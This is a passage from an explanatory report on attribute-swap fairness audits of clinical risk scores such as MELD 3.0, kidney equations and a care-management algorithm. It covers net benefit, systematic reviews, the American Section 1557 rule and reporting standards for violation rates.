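Auditors who can choose the distance between people can also choose whether a model passes. Räz (2023), in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, proves that some choices let every model pass. Suppose the records are detailed enough to tell everyone apart, the distance d between any two different people is 1, and the distance D between two results is never more than 1. Then D ≤ d for every pair, whatever the model does.

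Setting the distance between all people to zero is just as unhelpful, because a model can then pass only by giving everyone the same result.

A developer can also manipulate the scores without changing the distance. Räz shows that a model that satisfies the inequality still satisfies it after any transformation that never moves two scores further apart. In one of his examples, a group of job applicants is overrepresented among scores from 0.4 to 0.5. If the developer lowers every score in that range to 0.4 and shifts the higher scores down so that no gap grows, the change hurts that group most. The new scores still satisfy individual fairness, but a comparison of average scores between groups would reveal the change.

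The tolerance rate has the same weakness. In the table of six invented patients at the start, swapping sex changed the predicted risk of five by more than two percentage points, a tolerance rate of 83%. If the developer divides every risk by five and the clinic lowers its threshold from 10% to 2%, every patient gets the same recommendation as before. But the largest change is now 1.6 points, so the tolerance rate falls to zero, while the threshold rate stays at 50%. A calibration check would reveal the rescaling, because patients with a predicted risk of 2% would develop the disease about as often as those with a predicted risk of 10% did before.

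## Whether fewer violations mean better care

A low violation rate does not show that a score leads to good care, because a score can leave out sex or race and still serve some groups worse than others. CHARGE-AF has no sex input, but it missed far more future cases among older women than among men of the same age. This problem had larger consequences in a commercial algorithm that picked patients for extra support and in the score that ranks people waiting for a liver.

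### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

American health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so software helps to choose the patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues used the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients to examine one widely used algorithm. The algorithm used age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past costs but not race, so its violation rate for race was zero.

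The programme automatically selected patients with scores in the top 3%. At that cutoff, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, 26.3% more than the average of 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes and higher blood pressure than white patients with the same score.

The cause was the developers' choice of outcome. The algorithm predicted each patient's cost in the following year, and Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poverty, poor access to care and distrust of doctors. A calibration check against cost would have shown little wrong, because among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059.

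To test this explanation, Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models that differed only in what they predicted. When the model predicted total cost, Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3%. When it predicted the number of active chronic conditions, they made up 26.7%. Neither model used race, so the share of Black patients nearly doubled while the violation rate stayed at zero. (The study's better-known figure, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients with sicker Black patients until those at the cutoff were equally ill. The simulation used illnesses recorded during the year itself, which no model can know in advance, so 26.7% is a better guide to what retraining could achieve.)

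Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) audited the algorithm again in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, using 48,784 synthetic records that the original team had released. They converted the cost score into a predicted number of chronic conditions, then compared predictions with outcomes in groups of patients whose records indicated similar levels of illness. The average prediction was almost exactly right, at 1.35 conditions compared with 1.36 observed. But predictions were 0.78 conditions too low for patients with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, who made up a third of the data, and 0.19 to 0.72 too high in the four healthier groups.

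The new audit found two sources of the racial gap. Black patients were more likely than white patients (49% against 33%) to be in the group whose illness the score underestimated regardless of race. Within that group, the score also underestimated Black patients' illness by 0.61 conditions more than white patients'. Training a model on illness instead of cost, with the same inputs, reduced both problems. The overall racial gap shrank by 0.47 conditions, to 0.13. The illness model also had no detectable gap by sex, whereas the cost model overestimated women's illness by 0.73 conditions more than men's. The data are synthetic, so the sizes may differ for real patients, but the direction matches the original study.

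An attribute swap could not have detected any of this, because it tests how a model uses a field such as sex or race, and this model's problem was what it predicted.

### The liver score before it included sex

MELD, the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease, has set priority for liver transplants in the United States since 2002. The original version, described in Stanford Medicine's *New scoring system to fix sex disparity in liver transplants* (2022), combined blood tests for bilirubin (a sign of liver damage), creatinine and clotting time into a score from 6 to 40, with higher scores for sicker patients. A 2016 revision, MELD-Na, added sodium. Neither version used sex, so both had a violation rate of zero when sex was changed.

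At Stanford's hospitals, *Investigating real world consequences of biases in commonly used clinical calculators* found a C-statistic of 0.77 for women and 0.82 for men. Hospitals typically avoid listing patients who score below 15. Among patients below that level, 2.07% of women and 1.21% of men died. The 95% intervals overlap widely (0.78% to 3.64% and 0.45% to 2.08%), so this study alone is weak evidence, but national data also suggest that women fare worse. Mayo Clinic (2022) reports that women's transplant rate is 15% below men's, and *Validation of MELD3.0 in 2 centers from different continents* cites large studies in which women had 30% higher odds of death.

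Creatinine is the most likely cause. According to *GEMA-Na and MELD 3.0 severity scores to address sex disparities*, women have less muscle on average and therefore get fewer points for creatinine, as in the invented kidney example earlier. The original formula adds 9.57 × ln(creatinine). If a woman's creatinine is 1.3 when a man with equally poor kidneys has 1.5, she gets about 1.4 fewer points than he does (9.57 × ln(1.5/1.3)).

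The harm also depended on how the transplant system used the score. In 2012, new rules gave extra priority to patients with high scores. *Sex Differences in Excess Mortality* found that the pattern of sex differences changed afterwards and suggested that the rules may have directed livers away from women who were as sick as higher-scoring men. The violation rate was zero before and after the rules changed.

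### MELD 3.0 and the points for women

In July 2023 the United States adopted MELD 3.0, which adds the term

1.33 × F,

where F is 1 for women and 0 for men. It also adds albumin, a protein made by the liver, and caps creatinine at 3.0 mg/dL. The form has a separate field for this purpose, "Sex for the Purposes of Adult MELD Calculation", as Duong, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Reply*, explain. An auditor would have to swap that field, since changing the one for birth sex might leave the score as it was.

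Under MELD 3.0, a sex swap changes every patient's score by 1.33 points before rounding, except at the top and bottom of the scale. If any change counts as a violation, the rate for sex has risen from zero to nearly 100%. The rate is much lower if a violation means crossing a cutoff of 15. *Sex-based survival disparities persist in liver transplantation* (Di Napoli, Nydam and colleagues, 2026) reports an average score of 21.0 and a standard deviation of 10.3 among 95,211 American candidates. If scores were normally distributed, a swap would move about 4% of candidates across the cutoff. But this figure leaves out other patients a swap could affect, because livers go to the highest scores first and 1.33 points can change a patient's place in the queue at any level.

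The revision made the score less fair as measured by the violation rate, but evidence from before its adoption suggested that it would make care fairer. Healio's *MELD 3.0 corrects disparity in access to liver transplant for women* (2022) reports a C-statistic of 0.869 for MELD 3.0 and 0.862 for MELD-Na. *Meld 3.0 for Liver Allocation*, by Kwong, Weaver and colleagues, reports a simulation in which women received 38.8 transplants per 100 person-years and men received 42.3 under MELD-Na, compared with 41.2 for women and 40.8 for men under MELD 3.0. The simulation showed no difference in survival.

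Results since the change are mixed. The Hospitalist reports a 2024 conference presentation by Allison Kwong, who found that women had become more likely to join the waiting list and to receive a transplant, and less likely to die while on the list. But Di Napoli and colleagues compared patients who joined the list before and after the change, and report that women's disadvantage in survival persists.

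| Joined the list | Women alive after 180 days | Men alive after 180 days | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 to July 2023 | 92.94% | 93.89% | 0.95 points |
| July 2023 to September 2024 | 92.26% | 92.77% | 0.51 points |

The gap almost halved, though survival fell for both sexes. The study's standard errors imply a margin of error of about 1.5 points on the change in the gap, so the true gap may have narrowed, stayed the same or widened slightly.

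The comparison has other problems, so the study does not establish that MELD 3.0 failed. Anyone who joined the list after mid-January 2023 spent part of the 180 days under the new score, which makes the two periods less distinct. The analysis also excludes what happens to patients after they leave the list, so if more women get transplants, the survival figures do not include the benefit. Di Napoli and colleagues describe both periods as 443 days long, but their dates give 324 and 417 days.

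The sex term in MELD 3.0 is limited because it gives every woman the same 1.33 points whatever her height. Short women do worse on the waiting list, partly because many donated livers are too large for them. A term for height might help them more, but a sex swap would not detect it.

### Taking race out of kidney and infection scores

Kidney function equations estimate how much blood the kidneys filter, mainly from creatinine, age and sex. From 2009, many American laboratories used the CKD-EPI equation, which also multiplied the estimate by 1.159 for Black patients. Its 2021 replacement has no race term, so its violation rate for race is zero.

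Doctors diagnose chronic kidney disease when the estimate stays below 60 for at least three months. At that threshold, the old violation rate was the share of patients whose estimate without the multiplier was between 51.8 (60 divided by 1.159) and 60.

American patients can start accumulating waiting time for a transplant once their estimated kidney function falls to 20. A Black patient whose estimate was 18 before the multiplier ended up with 20.9 and could not start, while a white patient of the same age and sex with the same blood test could. If kidney function fell by three units a year, the multiplier would delay the start by about 11 months. In 2023 the American transplant network began requiring hospitals to credit Black candidates with the waiting time they had lost because of the old equations.

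The developers of the new equation refitted it instead of just deleting the multiplier, so estimates fell for Black patients and rose slightly for everyone else. As a result, more Black patients and fewer others met the definition of kidney disease. The new estimates tend to be a little lower than directly measured filtration for Black patients and a little higher for others. Low estimates can lead to earlier diagnosis and transplant listing for Black patients, but they can also lead doctors to withhold drugs or lower doses unnecessarily. *Investigating real world consequences of biases in commonly used clinical calculators* describes a more promising approach, which is to add cystatin, another substance in the blood that reflects kidney function, because a better measurement leaves less variation for race to explain.

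Data on individual decisions are available for UTICalc, a calculator that once used race. It estimates the risk of a urinary tract infection in feverish children under two, and recommends taking a urine sample by catheter when the risk is at least 2%. The 2018 version used race. The 2020 version kept it but alerted doctors when race alone had put a child above the threshold, which amounts to an attribute swap during the appointment. The 2022 version replaced race with the length of the fever and any earlier infections, so its violation rate for race is zero.

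*A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* compared the 2018 and 2022 versions. The racial gap in the share of infections detected fell from 44 to 14 percentage points. The recommendation changed for 34 of 112 Black children, mostly towards a catheter, and for 43 of 180 other children, mostly away from one. But expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probability, barely changed, from 0.9504 to 0.9499, and the difference in utility between the groups did not change significantly.

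The paper concludes that fairer predictions did not bring fairer outcomes, but its measure of outcomes is narrow. It derives utility from medical bills, so a missed infection counts only as the cost of a second emergency visit and about $4 of antibiotics, leaving out pain and kidney damage. Obermeyer and colleagues found problems with using money as a measure of health. The significance tests also used samples of only 100 children, too few to rule out a modest effect.

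### When race corrects for poor data

Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, argue that a model may need race as an input because other inputs are less reliable for some groups. Their example is family history of colorectal cancer. Among 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, Black participants were less likely than white participants to report a family history (5.9% vs. 8.4%) and more likely not to know whether they had one (7.2% vs. 4.4%), even though they developed the cancer slightly more often. "No family history" in a Black patient's record may therefore mean only that nobody asked or that the patient didn't know.

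The data fit this explanation. After adjustment for age, a reported family history raised the odds of cancer by 74% for white participants but made no difference for Black participants. A model without race had to give family history the same weight for everyone. It underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for white participants.

Zink and colleagues then added race and an interaction between race and family history. Calibration improved for both groups. Black participants made up 74.4% of the half of people with the highest predicted risk, up from 66.1%, so in this case removing race would have meant less screening for them. Ranking improved very little, with the C-statistic for Black participants rising from 0.608 to 0.611.

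The violation rate rises from zero in the model without race, because swapping race in the adjusted model changes everyone's predicted risk. The direction of the change depends on reported family history. Changing "white" to "Black" multiplies the odds by 1.38 for someone with no reported history, and by 1.38 × 0.56, or about 0.78, for someone with a reported history.

That second figure is also the best argument against the adjustment. A Black woman who knows for certain that her mother had colorectal cancer has information as good as any white patient's. The model still gives her 22% lower odds than a white woman with the same record, because other Black patients' records are less reliable. Predictions for Black patients improve on average, but hers gets worse. Individual fairness is meant to protect people in her position, and testing for violations catches this problem, which a calibration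 check by race would miss.

Better data would help her more than either model. A clinic could ask every patient about family history in the same way and record "don't know" separately. Zink and colleagues agree that medicine should not stop at correcting for poor data, but reply that models have to work with the records that exist now. Their family history data, however, date from 2002 to 2009, and an adjustment based on old gaps will become wrong as clinics close them.

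Some of the race effect may also come from differences in screening and access to care, which could raise Black patients' risk regardless of family history. The results held after the researchers accounted for education, income and insurance, which makes these differences less likely to be the whole explanation but doesn't rule them out.

The argument also requires an unbiased outcome, as Zink and colleagues acknowledge. In the care-management data, Black and white patients with the same score had about the same later health care costs, so adding race to a model of cost would have changed the scores little. Black patients would still have been sicker than white patients with the same score.

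### When group attributes make predictions worse

Adding sex or race to a model can also make it less accurate for the people those attributes describe. This happened for older women and younger men in Suriyakumar and colleagues' sleep apnoea model. They propose testing that no group has a higher error with the attributes in the model than without them, and that no group would get more accurate predictions by reporting a different sex, race or other attribute.

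The second test swaps the attribute and compares both predictions with what happened to the patient, to see which was more accurate. If a model predicts better for women when they are recorded as men, its sex term is harming them.

A standard logistic model failed one of these tests on error rate for at least one group in four of six clinical datasets. A more detailed study covered 2,066 intensive-care patients on continuous dialysis for kidney injury, about half of whom died. Adding sex and race reduced the overall error by 1.4 percentage points, to 27.1%, but raised it by 2.7 points for Black men and by 1.9 points for men who were neither Black nor white. For this last group, the error would have been 5.6 points lower if their records had given any other race.

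For Black women, the error fell by 3.5 points but was still 55.5%, higher than the 50% expected from a coin toss. A separate model for Black women reduced the error by about 33 points. These figures are rough because the test set had only about 413 patients across six groups.

Supporters of race-aware models can reply that the model was too crude. The standard method adds one fixed amount for each race and one for each sex, whereas Zink and colleagues let the effect of family history differ by race. Suriyakumar and colleagues found that richer models often helped, but no method worked everywhere. In another dataset, training separate models raised the error by 10% for HIV-positive patients over 30. Suriyakumar and colleagues conclude that developers should include race only with evidence that it improves predictions, and should check each group separately.

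They also raise an objection that applies even if including race makes a model more accurate. Race may stand in for poverty, pollution or poor access to care. When a model uses race, it attributes the resulting differences in health to something nobody can change, which may discourage efforts to deal with the causes. Supporters of including race reply that omitting it doesn't remove those causes either, and can lead a model to underestimate the risks of the patients who suffer from them.

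### Net benefit

Both sides need a way to weigh the patients a model helps against those it harms. Net benefit does this by subtracting unnecessary treatments from useful ones, on a scale set by the decision threshold t:

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t).

N is the number of patients. TP (true positives) is the number of patients the model flags who have the disease or will develop it. FP (false positives) is the number it flags who neither have it nor will develop it.

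The weight is t/(1 − t) because the threshold t is the risk at which treating and not treating should be equally good. At that risk, the chance of helping (t) times the benefit equals the chance of treating needlessly (1 − t) times the harm, so the harm is t/(1 − t) times the benefit. With a threshold of 10%, the harm is 1/9 of the benefit, so nine unnecessary treatments cancel out one useful one.

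In a hypothetical clinic with 1,000 women and 1,000 men, a blood test gives a low, medium or high result. The same result means a higher risk for women than for men.

| Test result | Patients of each sex | Women's risk | Men's risk | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 500 | 3% | 1% | 2% |
| Medium | 300 | 14% | 5% | 9.5% |
| High | 200 | 30% | 20% | 25% |

A model without sex predicts the average risk across women and men. At a 10% threshold, it flags only patients with a high result. It flags 200 of every 1,000 women, of whom 60 have the disease and 140 do not, so the net benefit is 60 − 140/9, or 44.4 per 1,000. It also flags 200 of every 1,000 men, but only 40 of them have the disease, so the net benefit is 40 − 160/9, or 22.2 per 1,000.

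A model that includes sex also flags the 300 women with a medium result. Of these women, 42 have the disease and 258 do not, so the women's net benefit rises to 102 − 398/9, or 57.8, while the men's stays the same. Changing a patient's sex now changes the recommendation for all 600 patients with a medium result, a violation rate of 30%.

Now suppose that a third developer gets the sex adjustment backwards and flags men with a medium result instead of women.

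| Model | Violation rate for sex | Net benefit per 1,000 women | Net benefit per 1,000 men | Net benefit per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without sex | 0% | 44.4 | 22.2 | 33.3 |
| With sex | 30% | 57.8 | 22.2 | 40.0 |
| With sex, adjustment backwards | 30% | 44.4 | 5.6 | 25.0 |

Of the first two models, the one that omits sex has the lower violation rate but also the lower net benefit. The last two have the same violation rate, although one is the best of the three for patients and the other is the worst. An auditor could tell these two apart by the direction of change, but would still need outcome data to know which direction was right.

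### How much race adds to decisions

Net benefit also explains why race may matter less than its effect on calibration suggests. Treating a patient whose true risk is r adds r − (1 − r) × t/(1 − t), which simplifies to

(r − t)/(1 − t).

The closer a patient's risk is to the treatment threshold, the less the decision matters. If the threshold is 10% and adding race corrects a prediction from 9% to 11%, treating that patient adds the value of 0.011 true positives, so 90 such corrections would equal one true positive. If 5% of patients had their predictions corrected this way, the gain would be equivalent to about 0.6 true positives per 1,000 patients.

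Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer in *A framework for considering the value of race and ethnicity in estimating disease risk*. Leaving out race made calibration much worse. But at least 95% of people would have got the same decision either way, and most of the others were close to the threshold, so the average gain from using race was small.

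An average over everyone can hide a larger effect on a small group. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, point out another problem with comparing groups. If nobody gets treatment, ordinary net benefit is zero in every group, even though a group with more disease suffers more. Their subgroup net benefit therefore starts from the share of people without the disease:

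subgroup net benefit = 1 − π + λ × net benefit,

where π is the share who have or will develop the disease and λ is the proportion of cases that treatment prevents. A group with no disease scores 1.

They tested this on models that predict type 2 diabetes within five years, using 477,558 people in the UK Biobank. People with a risk above 15% would join a diet and exercise programme, which prevents 58% of cases. With no programme, the subgroup net benefit was 9,801 per 10,000 for white people and 9,380 for Asian people. A model that included ethnicity raised these to 9,808 and 9,435.

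The model without ethnicity had a violation rate of zero, but it underestimated risk for Asian people, the group with the most diabetes. It gave them 32 fewer units of benefit per 10,000 than the model with ethnicity (95% interval 16 to 49), so their gain over no programme was about 23 units instead of 55.

This result is compatible with the small average gain Coots and colleagues found. Asian people made up 2.1% of the sample, so a loss of 32 per 10,000 among them is about 0.7 per 10,000 across the population. Whether that is negligible depends on whether one judges it by the effect on the average patient or on the worst-off group.

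The argument about patients close to the threshold is also weaker when treatment is scarce. A clinic can prescribe a statin to everyone whose risk is above 10%, but a donated liver can go to only one person. A very sick patient can therefore miss out on a transplant because of an error in the score, even if the score is far from any fixed cutoff.

Net benefit is also limited because it assumes that the threshold correctly reflects the balance of benefit and harm, and that this balance is the same for everyone in a group. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* notes that it also adds up gains and losses linearly, so it cannot represent the preferences of a patient who would accept many unnecessary tests to avoid a small chance of disaster.

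Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues also considered a lottery that would send a random 5% of people to the diabetes programme. As long as the draw stays the same, changing a person's recorded ethnicity cannot change who is picked, so the violation rate is zero. The lottery would narrow the gap between white and Asian people by 25 per 10,000, but by leaving both groups worse off than if there were no programme, because so many of the people picked would not need it.

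## How often the metric is used and what rules ask for

Medical researchers seldom measure individual fairness, and reviews give little information on how many studies have used attribute swaps. Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026), in *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, searched five databases for papers published from January 2014 to October 2024 and followed up citations until May 2025. They found 63 fairness metrics in 42 papers; 61 of the metrics compare groups and two compare individuals.

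The count of two understates how much research swaps sex or race, because Matos and colleagues left out causal measures that, like a violation rate, need a prediction for a hypothetical version of the patient. Matos and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for terms such as "fairness" and "metric", and avoided "bias", "parity" and "disparity" as too ambiguous. A paper like Vasan and van den Heuvel's, which compares Black and white versions of the same risk profile, could easily lack the required words. Only 19 of the 42 papers came from the database search, and the other 23 came from citations.

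Both individual metrics are for survival models, which predict how long a patient will go without an event such as death. Matos and colleagues rate them "inadvisable" until researchers have validated them properly and explained how to compute them. They did not assess the violation rate, but a similar objection applies to it because a lower rate does not necessarily mean better care, as the liver score shows.

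In *Algorithmic individual fairness and healthcare*, Anderson and Visweswaran searched four databases in November 2024 for work on individual fairness and included 32 papers from all fields. Ten of these compared people with counterfactual versions of themselves. That category also includes causal tests, so fewer than ten may have used a plain swap. The search terms were narrow (in PubMed, "algorithmic individual fairness"), so the search could have missed papers about "flip rates" or "causal discrimination".

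Six of the 32 papers were about health care. As Anderson and Visweswaran describe them, none counted the patients whose results changed after a swap. One discussed fairness in clinical trials, and another used hospital records to study deaths from MRSA, an antibiotic-resistant infection. In a third, researchers asked 12 people about systems that predict child maltreatment. Many of them were sceptical of individual fairness, and one found it "tricky to compare things this way".

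*Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Rountree, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed highly cited papers on risk models for cardiovascular disease and covid-19, found through Google Scholar in November 2023. None of the 45 papers (23 on cardiovascular disease and 22 on covid-19) evaluated any fairness metric, although some compared accuracy between sexes or races. At least 33 of the papers used sex as an input and 16 used race or ethnicity, so it would often have been possible to change these inputs and compare the scores. Less-cited papers may report fairness metrics more or less often.

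Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*, reviewed 35 studies that tried to reduce bias, most of them about racial bias. All 35 used group measures, and none used an individual or counterfactual one. Four removed protected attributes from the model, which would have reduced the violation rate for those attributes to zero, but one of the four reported no effect on bias. Gadhoumi and colleagues suggest that group measures are more common because they are easier to interpret and do not require predictions for hypothetical patients.

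Their search stopped in November 2022, before large language models came into wide use. The other three searches also ended too early to include most of the triage audits described above, so the reviews can't show whether swaps have become more common since.

### Reporting guidance

TRIPOD+AI is a 2024 guideline on what researchers should report about clinical prediction models. Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models*, describe fairness reporting as mandatory under guidelines such as TRIPOD+AI. But Matos and colleagues find that both TRIPOD+AI and STANDING Together, a set of recommendations on diversity and transparency in health data, treat fairness "with caution and minimal specificity". They link this to poor understanding of the available metrics.

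Neither paper mentions a requirement to test a score by changing a patient's sex or race. If the guidelines specify as little as Matos and colleagues say, a developer could probably follow them by only comparing groups.

Chakradeo and colleagues worked with three clinicians and three patients with type 2 diabetes to write questions that health workers can ask about an algorithm. They encourage "what if" questions, which are close to the idea behind a swap. But many of their questions are about things a swap can't test, such as who developed the algorithm and for which population. For example, Danish doctors compare the growth of unborn babies with charts based on Scandinavian data, which may misclassify healthy babies of Southeast Asian descent as too small. If the chart has no field for ethnicity, its violation rate for ethnicity is zero even if it misclassifies these babies.

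### The American rule on decision support tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the American health care law of 2010, prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. It covers race, colour, national origin, sex, age and disability. A 2024 rule applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools", which include formulas, calculators and risk assessment tools, according to Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI*. The rule therefore covers clinical risk scores. Its text, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, places three duties on hospitals and other covered organisations:

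1. They must not discriminate through their use of these tools.
2. They must make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race, sex or another protected attribute.
3. For each tool they identify, they must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination.

*The future of algorithmic nondiscrimination compliance in the affordable care act* (La Cava, Cohen and Aysola, 2026) gives 1 May 2025 as the compliance deadline. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule that extended sex discrimination to cover gender identity. The court did not strike down the section on decision support tools, and a June 2026 notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirms that the rule's other provisions "remain in force".

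In July 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) narrowed related regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race, colour and national origin. HHS will no longer hold organisations liable under those regulations for policies that have unequal effects but are not intended to discriminate. It will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intent. LeadingAge (2026), an association of aged-care providers, reports that the change took effect immediately and without a public comment period.

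The announcement doesn't mention Section 1557, so its effect on decision support tools is uncertain. The effect could be large, because Section 1557 relies on older civil rights laws for enforcement, and La Cava and colleagues expected most lawsuits over these tools to concern unequal effects. Patients can also sue under Section 1557, but it is unclear how often they will.

Hospitals also depend on developers for information about their tools. La Cava and colleagues describe a separate federal rule that required developers of certified health software to publish summaries of how they manage the risks of predictive tools. In October 2026 the federal office for health information technology (ONC) issued a deregulatory rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, that also covers decision support, so these disclosure requirements may have changed.

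### Whether a low rate shows compliance

A low violation rate would not show that a hospital complies with Section 1557. The rule sets no acceptable rate, and HHS wrote in a letter that the rule "does not prescribe which steps" organisations must take to identify risky tools. According to La Cava and colleagues, the rule also has no general safe harbour, meaning a set of steps that would guarantee compliance.

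The second and third duties apply to any tool that uses a protected input, even if that input rarely changes the result. CHA2DS2-VASc has a violation rate of zero for sex when women and men have separate thresholds. It still uses sex, so a hospital would have to identify the score and consider the risk of discrimination.

Those two duties don't apply to a score without protected inputs, but the general ban does. La Cava and colleagues point out that many of the best-known cases of bias involve such scores, including the care-management algorithm that predicted cost. They would prefer hospitals to start with tools used where health outcomes already differ between groups. Matos and colleagues describe a model by Ravindranath and colleagues that predicts which glaucoma patients will need surgery. The difference between the shares of men and women flagged was 0.134 when the model left out sensitive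 attributes and 0.038 when it included them. An auditor who looked only at violation rates would have preferred the version without sensitive attributes, despite its larger gap.

A high violation rate gives a hospital reason to ask whether the evidence justifies the difference in scores, but it doesn't prove a breach, because the rule does not ban protected inputs. La Cava and colleagues worry that hospitals will avoid tools with protected inputs to escape the monitoring, even when those tools work better. Choosing tools by their violation rate would create the same incentive.

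Hospitals will still be tempted to use swaps because changing sex or race in a published formula takes minutes. HHS's cost estimate assumed that an organisation could review all its tools in one hour, but La Cava and colleagues note that reviewing one kidney function equation with two variables took ten months.

Swaps also help with combinations of attributes, which the rule covers. La Cava and colleagues divided 198,823 emergency admissions at a Boston hospital by sex, race, age and language. Only about 20% of the resulting groups were large enough to detect a difference between outcome rates of 40% and 50%. A swap needs no separate comparison group, so it can reveal an effect even among a few patients. But the violation rate for a small group is still imprecise. Finding no violations among 40 patients is compatible with a true rate of about 7%.

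Matos and colleagues point to a group measure called conditional statistical parity as consistent with European Union non-discrimination law. It compares how often a model flags people in different groups after allowing for legitimate differences, such as other illnesses.

### What a published rate should include

Readers need more than a percentage to interpret a violation rate. Matos and colleagues criticise fairness research for seldom giving confidence intervals and for using thresholds that may have no clinical rationale. Rountree and colleagues find that researchers usually report a single figure without an interval. Naming the inputs also matters because two of the duties in the American rule depend on them. The table lists the details readers need, with examples from earlier sections.

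| Detail | What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs swapped | The fields and categories changed, any linked fields or thresholds, and how several race swaps became one rate | MELD 3.0 has its own sex field, so changing birth sex may do nothing |
| Threshold | The cut-off, whether clinics use it, and how many patients exceed it | One model had a rate of 8.6% at a 10% threshold and 0.6% at 50% |
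| Tolerance | The smallest change in risk that counts, if the rate uses one | Raising it from two points to five cut one rate from 40.5% to 10.0% |
| Patients | Their number, where they came from and whom the auditor excluded | A race swap changed 22.1% of simulated male profiles but 10.8% of Framingham participants |
| Direction | The changes each way, separately for each swap | DeepSeek and Mistral had similar rates, but only DeepSeek's changes clearly went against women |
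| Noise | How often results change when nothing in the record does | Mistral changed its answer about as often on identical cases |
| Interval | The 95% interval, allowing for repeated use of the same patients | No violations in 300 patients can still mean a true rate of 1% |

The report should also identify the version of the model, because retraining can change the rate.

Suppose a software company announces that its sepsis alarm treats men and women equally, and that changing gender altered only 2% of results in a test on 400 patients. The company has reported the number of patients and the field it changed, but little else.

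"Result" is undefined and could mean an alarm or a change in predicted risk above some tolerance. The 2% is eight of the 400 patients. If a result means an alarm, eight is few if the alarm went off for 200 patients, but many if it went off for 20. The 95% interval runs from about 0.9% to 3.9% and applies only to patients like those in the test. If they were mostly healthy people awaiting routine surgery, few would have been near the threshold, and the rate in an intensive-care unit could be much higher.

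The claim of equal treatment also depends on the direction of the changes. An even split, with the male version of the patient setting off the alarm in four cases and the female version in the other four, would show no sign of a systematic effect. If the male version set it off in all eight, chance would be an unlikely explanation, because all eight would go the same way by chance less than 1% of the time. If the alarm uses a language model, some or all of the eight changes might have happened on a rerun without a swap. The company has not mentioned race.

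A more useful announcement would be:

> We changed only the recorded sex of 400 adults admitted to the general wards of one hospital in March 2026, excluding pregnant patients. The alarm goes off at the hospital's threshold, a predicted risk of 10%. It went off for 20 patients with their sex as originally recorded. Swapping the recorded sex changed whether it went off for eight patients (2.0%, 95% interval 0.9% to 3.9%). Four women gained an alarm and one lost hers when recorded as men, and three men lost theirs when recorded as women. Scoring both versions of every record a second time changed no results. We counted every change in the alarm, however small the change in risk, and did not test race.

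The swap changed eight results in a test with only 20 alarms, and the male version set off the alarm in seven of those eight. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 7% of the time, so the evidence that the alarm favours men is weak. To find out whether using sex helps or harms patients, the company would have to record who developed sepsis and compare the alarm's net benefit for women and men with and without sex as an input.
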